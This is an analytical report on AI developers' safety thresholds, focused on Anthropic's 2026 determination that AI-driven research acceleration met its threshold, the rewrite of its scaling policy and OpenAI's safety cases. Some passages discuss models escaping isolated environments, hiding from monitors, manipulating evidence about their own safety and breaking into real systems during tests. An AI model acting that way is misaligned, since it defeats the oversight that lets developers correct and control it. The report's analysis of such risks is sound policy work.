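METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic concluded that it had not yet met the threshold, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to a less than twofold acceleration.

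METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in Anthropic's private version. METR thought the public version understated what was happening, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

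The figure of 1.97 is "less than a factor of 2", but nobody can measure progress that finely. METR's later interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and a company whose true figure was anywhere in that range could have seen much the same data. Anthropic had also reworded the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the report covers, making it harder to meet. It gave a sensible reason for the change, and no public evidence shows that the older wording would have led to a different answer. But when a result is this close to the threshold, small choices of wording and baseline can decide it.

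### How both November statements can hold

The decision came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. An amended version on 2 November added that the company had already identified one only after the fact, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* notes that Anthropic still had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

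The system card for Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. As Zinner quotes it, Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. In a second amendment to the prospectus on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it had not based this conclusion on what it had observed from current models.

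The difference arises because there are two routes to the threshold. Mythos 5.2 does not meet the first, since it cannot replace the staff. The second depends on whether the company observes *or expects* a doubling, not on what any one model can do, so Anthropic can meet it with models that it has not yet finished. Version 2.2 had already covered "projected" progress in 2025.

METR's central figures suggest why expectation mattered. With the old rate of progress set at 1, the new rate is 1.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.18. The new rate is then only about 1.6 times the rate without AI, and a doubling would require about 2.4. On these very uncertain numbers, Anthropic had not yet qualified under its second route by observation, but it could still qualify through a forecast that the next models would continue the acceleration.

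A good reason to let forecasts count is that a company that waits for proof that research has sped up will prepare its safeguards too late. Benchmark scores arrive only after a developer has finished the research and trained the model, so they show how fast research was moving some months ago. If a company releases a model every two months and needs three models to be sure that the trend has changed, it may by then have been working at double speed for half a year and made as much progress as it used to make in a year.

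But outsiders would find it hard to show that Anthropic was wrong, because a forecast is harder to dispute than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner points out that METR lists "forecasts of metrics for future models" among the material it could not share. Anthropic also had mixed incentives. A company has to warn investors about serious risks in its prospectus, which favours early disclosure, but telling them that research is about to accelerate also makes the company sound valuable. The determination is more believable because it came days after METR had independently found a similar rate of progress.

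### What the determination requires

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model at the higher level of this threshold needed at least enough security to stop a state from stealing it. Anthropic also expected to have to explain how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue their own goals. The current policy instead separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

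Its own plans for this threshold are:

- to pursue ambitious research projects on protecting models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by staff or by models;
- to assess the alignment of its models systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
- to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding them;
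- to publish risk reports on the results, with at least one outside review.

Anthropic had finished one of these before the determination. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for attacking its own safeguards. It compared the system with the bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. This is progress on preventing misuse of biology, but such misuse is not the main danger when a company's own models help to build their successors.

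Anthropic warned in its prospectus that as Claude takes on more of the company's work, the company could lose track of parts of it, until no person or group could understand or control them. The logs address that danger more directly, because complete records would let staff reconstruct what a model had done. Staff would still depend largely on other AI systems to read the records, since nobody could review them all by hand.

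Anthropic explains in a footnote that this list of plans only summarises commitments from elsewhere in its policy, so the determination creates no new duties. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. Its recommendations for the industry are far stricter. Under them, developers should make a strong argument that neither a leading state nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could steal a model and use it to cause a catastrophe. Developers should also consider whether models have manipulated the evidence about their own safety, since AI may have produced much of that evidence by then. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

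Two firmer rules depend on the term "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the AI research threshold. One requires Anthropic to obtain a full outside review when a risk report covers such a model and leaves out important information. In November the company declared the threshold met but did not say that any existing model had crossed it, so it could argue that the rule does not yet apply. METR's review covered the relevant part of the August report anyway, which suggests that Anthropic is willing to go beyond the minimum.

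The same term triggers Anthropic's remaining promises to delay development, which replaced an earlier and less conditional commitment to pause. These promises cover models that Anthropic will "imminently" develop, but one applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and OpenAI is openly trying to build an automated researcher by March 2028. The other applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show its risks are under control. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race with little trust between companies.

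### The response

Mowshowitz published his reaction to METR's findings on 9 November, a day before the determination. He was not surprised by them, and thought that people who were should ask why they had expected so little. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Her view doesn't contradict her colleagues' doubts about July, because she was judging the situation several months and several models later.

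Mowshowitz calls the situation "rather grim" and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That goes well beyond what METR measured. A doubling over one year is weak evidence about the next, especially when the estimate could be as low as 1.3. McCandlish also notes that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. But Mowshowitz is right that those who expected little acceleration have so far been wrong, and METR found nothing that would clearly stop the acceleration.

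The findings were also awkward for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. METR's figures compare a whole year with the period before it, and Anthropic did most of that year's work before Amodei wrote the essay, so they do not show that he ignored his own advice. But by those figures, Anthropic would have to give up half its rate of progress just to return to the pace of 2025.

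Anthropic says it is still evaluating what the determination means and will publish more. Infobae reports that the company is considering changing its policy "to keep humans in charge" of developing its most advanced models. Anthropic does not expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human supervision or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible.

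## Can thresholds be defined in advance?

Anthropic used three wordings of its AI research threshold between February and July 2026, and in November it declared, based on a forecast, that the latest one had been met. Critics could fairly ask whether anyone can write a good threshold before the relevant models exist. Their case combines several claims, some much harder to answer than others: that nobody can predict models' abilities, that test results near a threshold are ambiguous, that danger depends on more than the model, and that developers can change rules they write for themselves.

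### The case for rough thresholds

Anthropic built its 2023 policy on **if-then commitments**. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help create biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Holden Karnofsky, who had defined transformative AI in 2016, developed this kind of policy with METR and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He calls the ability that triggers the commitment a **tripwire capability**.

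People who disagree about the future of AI can still agree in advance on which capabilities should trigger action. Someone who doubts that a model will ever guide a novice through building a weapon gives up little by promising to act if one does. The promise also imposes little burden until models come close to that ability, whereas a general slowdown imposes a heavy one from the first day.

Karnofsky wanted these policies to push companies to prepare safeguards in time, to try out practices that lawmakers could later adopt, and to build agreement about which abilities are dangerous. A threshold set slightly in the wrong place can still serve the first two aims. A company that has publicly promised a safeguard will be embarrassed to launch without it, even if experts would have set the threshold somewhat higher or lower.

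Karnofsky thinks this worked for jailbreaks. Protecting Claude against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons required work from researchers, engineers, customer staff and outside partners, many of whom had other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have reached its current level of protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He has an interest in the policy's reputation, but his account explains how a written threshold can change what a large company does.

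### Abilities that nobody predicted

Pachocki has admitted that OpenAI did not know in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) likewise lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A model could therefore go from well below a threshold to well above it between two rounds of tests.

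An if-then commitment has to describe an ability, but it doesn't have to forecast when that ability will appear. Anthropic and OpenAI both named the right kind of ability well in advance. Anthropic described help with biological weapons about 20 months before it first had a model for which it could not rule that out. OpenAI defined Critical cyber capability 17 months before it declared that Astra had reached it.

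Anthropic's early threshold for autonomous replication was less successful. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards once a model showed some ability to survive and copy itself without human help. The company later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that the abilities it had specified did not justify those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt further tests. This mistake did little harm because the threshold was too cautious, but a company might discover that a threshold was too high only after someone had been hurt.

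A safety margin reduces that risk. Suppose experts agree only that danger begins somewhere between 60 and 100 points on a test, and consider every point in that range equally likely. A threshold at 80 would trigger safeguards before the danger begins in half of cases, one at 70 in three quarters, and one at 60 in all. Setting a threshold this way doesn't require knowing exactly where the danger starts, but lower thresholds would also put safeguards on more harmless models.

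Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold margin in effective computation, a measure that also counts gains from better training methods. Suppose a company tests its models at every fourfold increase, and a model just misses the warning level. By the next test, the model has almost four times the effective computation, which is still inside the margin. But if improvements after training are worth another doubling, the total is nearly eight times, and the model may already have passed the threshold.

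The margin proved hard to use. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not confidently predict how much margin a model had. It replaced the number with a general requirement to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. A margin works best when ability grows smoothly, so the objection about sudden jumps still partly applies.

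### Ambiguous evidence near the threshold

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its quick tests did not support a strong argument that the risk was either low or high, and longer trials finished only after more powerful models were available.

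This problem also arises outside biology. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, which was then the company's lower AI research threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI at first found only that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra.

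Karnofsky now thinks he was wrong to imagine a single "risk line". A useful line would have to come early enough to prevent serious danger, but late enough for the evidence to convince governments. A company could spend a long time unable to show that its model is safe or to persuade anyone that it is dangerous. Nine months after Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk without them was high.

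A precautionary designation solves part of this problem, because the company acts without waiting for proof. Whether that is sensible depends on how burdensome the response is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers see a 20% chance that a model is above a threshold. If it is, leaving it unprotected would do 10 units of harm, and safeguards would prevent all of it. Safeguards would then prevent an expected 2 units of harm (20% of 10). The company should use filters if their burden is equivalent to 1 unit of harm, but it should not accept a pause with a burden of 5 units unless the testers come to think the chance is above 50%.

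Ambiguity about whether a threshold has been crossed weakens it most when the required response would do serious harm to the developer's business. Filters for biological weapons inconvenience some customers, but Anthropic could apply them on suspicion. If it stopped work on its best models, it could lose its competitive position, and few people would accept that on the same doubtful evidence that justified the filters.

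A developer can also tie a duty to a comparison between models, which is usually much easier to judge than whether a model has reached a human level of skill. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It therefore owed a report on Opus 4.6 whether or not that model could replace a junior researcher. A rule like this will require some unnecessary reports. That is acceptable, but it might not be if the rule required a pause instead of a report.

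### Danger that comes from outside the model

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI does not carry a fixed probability of disaster. Whether someone can misuse a system to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well staff can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back.

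Anthropic's release of its Mythos models illustrates this. In a public reply to a critic, which thezvi reprints, Amodei says Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, it gave them to a limited set of partners for cyber defence. Amodei says many companies secured their systems in that time, and Anthropic strengthened its own safeguards. If so, a general release in February would have been more dangerous than the one in June even if the models' abilities were the same, and a threshold based only on ability would not distinguish between the two.

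However, developers can use a capability threshold to decide when to examine the other factors that make a model dangerous, so the threshold doesn't have to measure the whole danger. A company that finds strong cyber skills in a model can then ask who will use it, what they might attack and how well the likely targets can defend themselves.

A threshold can also depend on how people use a model. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy lists "capability or usage" thresholds, including one for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". It applies to AI systems that are moderately able to pursue goals and deceive people, and that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets. The same model might be below this threshold when it only answers customers' questions and above it when it helps to train its successor.

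A company can cross a threshold like this without building anything new. It might give an old model access to more of its computers, or let employees stop checking the model's work. Tests before each release would miss such a change, so the company also has to review its models when it gives them new permissions.

Conditions outside the company are harder to write into a rule. Attackers may get better tools, or hospitals may repair the flaws that made them easy targets. A fixed baseline stops competitors' releases from shifting the threshold, but the danger at that threshold will still change over time. Developers can account for this by revising their threat models regularly, although every revision is also an opportunity to loosen the rules.

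### Who can change the rules

Anthropic's policy shows how easily a developer can move its own threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

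Some changes have come at awkward times. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level before it developed models at the current one. In May, the same month it activated its ASL-3 security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that its biological threat models involved many people gaining access to an unprotected model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. This is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made the change well before it had to meet the standard.

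A company may also keep a threshold's wording but let its interests bias how it judges the evidence. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, because crossing a higher threshold would have forced a pause or slowdown with little visible benefit to the public. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But ambiguity near a threshold may make several answers defensible, and this kind of pressure can then push a company towards the one that avoids a pause or slowdown.

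Freezing the thresholds would be a poor solution because some early ones are bound to be wrong. Anthropic would still be applying its 2023 replication threshold, and OpenAI could not add monitoring for risks it discovered in July 2026. Written thresholds let outsiders see what has changed, and Anthropic keeps a public log of its revisions. A written policy also gives a company specific rules against which to report its failures. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed several failures to follow its own rules, including a round of tests that finished three days late and others that lacked basic elicitation techniques.

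Even so, outsiders who see a threshold move can only complain. Better tests would do less to answer this objection than any of the others, because it concerns who has the authority to decide. Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. Its policy says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough.

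### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026: the ambiguous evidence, a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation, and safeguards at the higher levels that it might be unable to build alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which says that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined. It could have defined them to be easy to satisfy, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

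The biggest change was to the commitment to pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (The Indian Express) reports that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic still promises to delay in a few narrow situations, such as when it has a clear lead.

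The old commitment also had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through the earlier versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The clause in the second version was much broader, and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that its promise was binding.

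| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general duty to pause |
| Security against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Required, whatever competitors do |
| Future safeguards | Higher safety levels, largely undefined | Public goals with target dates, not binding |
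| Public account of risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

In the new risk reports, Anthropic must go beyond a model's test results and explain how someone could cause harm with its models, how its safeguards address that, how much risk remains, and why the benefits justify it. Each report covers every publicly released model and any internal model that adds significant risk, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human involvement. The company must also describe safeguards that lapsed or changed since the last report, which discourages staff from quietly abandoning them.

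The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report if a major reason for going ahead with a dangerous model is that it adds little risk because competitors' models are just as dangerous. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Anthropic must also explain how it has tried to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic now uses a Frontier Safety Roadmap to push itself to improve. The roadmap contains goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable, and the company reports publicly on its progress. On 2 April, less than six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met two of these goals, which were to launch ambitious security research projects and to write an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it, and Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed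 ones. The early successes suggest that a company can look reliable by choosing goals it expects to meet.

Anthropic gives outside reviewers a nearly complete version of a risk report and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. The policy requires a full review only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. In April, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews and approve reviewers, which makes the process somewhat less dependent on the company's executives.

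Version 3.0 also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of risks, along with its references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not explain these changes. Cyber operations had never been a formal category in the policy, but the company had been assessing them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that by August, Anthropic had found evidence that its models had broken into real systems during tests. Break-ins on that scale might not have met Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe, but they make the unexplained removal look worse.

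### The dispute over the dropped pledge

Karnofsky led the rewrite and defends it as a correction of design flaws. He thinks a public commitment works best when its goal is difficult but achievable, as it was for the jailbreak protections. The old policy's higher thresholds seemed to require security against attacks by states, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing AI development, possibly for years. Staff could either attempt projects that were very unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope the deadline never arrived.

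He also doubts that a pause by one company would help. He expects that if Anthropic paused while its evidence was still ambiguous, it would look alarmist and some competitors would see an opportunity. He says voluntary pauses were never a core aim of these policies. He still thinks a pause by one company could be right in some future situation, but he does not trust anyone to specify that situation in advance.

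Critics saw version 3.0 as the end of voluntary pauses. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argues that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. In a follow-up two days later, he calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change its contents at any time. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports a related fear that risk could now rise gradually without any single event setting off an alarm.

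Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive. They point out that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while defending a release would not cause the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything comparable. But they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they prefer a company that is honest about what it will do to one that keeps a promise only until it becomes inconvenient.

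Both sides can cite later events. In February, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Less than nine months later, the company declared its AI research threshold met. The same conclusion under the old policy would have required Anthropic to secure its models against states, pause, or use the escape clause. The company might also have been tempted to find that the threshold had not quite been met. This supports Karnofsky's view that it was better to change the policy before the pressure became acute. It also means Anthropic withdrew its strongest promise shortly before the promise could have mattered.

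In autumn 2026, the safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the rewrite in a list of complaints about Anthropic. Amodei defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility and cited the delayed release of Mythos as evidence that the company still makes sacrifices for safety. The delay shows that a company can hold a model back without a general duty to pause. But Anthropic chose when the delay began and ended, so outsiders can learn little from it about what the company would do if waiting threatened its survival.

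By November, Amodei was calling for laws with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, but he thinks the industry has to slow down. This fits Anthropic's argument that one company cannot bear the burden alone. Williams and Freund had said in March that, because Anthropic made this argument, it had an obligation to push harder for regulation.

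### Safety cases instead of thresholds

A **safety case** is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When one is required, the developer has to justify each use of a model even if no one has identified a dangerous ability, whereas under a capability threshold, extra duties begin when testers find such an ability or cannot rule one out.

In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage of development to the next. The protections it relies on change along the way:

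- **Research:** staff train and test the model in isolated environments without live internet access. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.
- **Internal deployment:** employees use the model for practical work, with access to more systems. The model's own alignment becomes more important, together with controls on what it can do.
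- **External deployment:** people and organisations outside the company can use the model, and OpenAI again relies more on alignment and controls than it did during research.

At every stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This deals well with the objection that danger depends on circumstances, because the same model needs a new argument when it gains new access. It can also catch problems that a capability threshold would miss. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level but held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, so the level alone did not decide which model it released.

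But OpenAI has not said how much protection is "sufficient". The word is vague in the same way as "meaningful uplift" in a threshold, and OpenAI's leaders judge whether either standard is met. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* already provided for this judgement before a release. The new process requires it earlier and more often, but does not give outsiders a clearer way to check it.

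Two reviewers could agree on how often each protection fails and still disagree about whether the combination is sufficient, because they make different assumptions about whether the failures are independent. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of escaping its isolated environment during a year, and monitors miss 1 in 20 escapes. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 1 in 2,000. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be skilled enough to hide from the monitors. If the monitors would miss every escape by such a model, the chance is 1 in 100, or 20 times as high.

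Safety cases also tend to contain their own capability thresholds. Anthropic's August risk report is organised much like a safety case, and its argument about misaligned models begins with the claim that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". If models become better at hiding what they do, that claim will eventually fail and the argument will have to rely more on its other claims. Someone still has to decide how much covert ability is too much, and a developer that waits to decide until it needs to defend a launch will face the pressure that Karnofsky described.

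The quality of a safety case also depends on how much time people have to examine it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly made its safety reviews much shorter since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of preparedness, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". OpenAI now says its new requirements slow its releases, which suggests the reviews have some effect.

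Safety cases and thresholds are therefore more useful together. A safety case can take account of a model's users, access and protections, which nobody can fully anticipate when setting an early threshold. The threshold can still establish in advance when the developer needs a stronger case and which test results would invalidate the existing one.

### What an early threshold would need

A developer writing a threshold for models that do not exist yet could check that it has:

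- **A concrete scenario:** who uses the model, with what skills and resources, to do what, compared with a fixed baseline.
- **A rule for doubt:** which tests count, and what the developer does if they neither confirm the ability nor rule it out.
- **A margin:** a warning level below the threshold, and new tests after a set period or amount of progress.
- **A feasible response:** safeguards that the developer can build alone and has ready before a model reaches the threshold, with any steps that need other companies or governments listed separately.
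- **Coverage before release:** the same rules for training, testing and internal use, and a new review whenever a model gains significant access.
- **A check for unlisted abilities:** a broad search for new dangers after any large jump in general ability.
- **Control over changes:** published reasons for every revision, approval by someone who does not profit from the launch, and no relaxed wording for a model whose results the developer has already seen.
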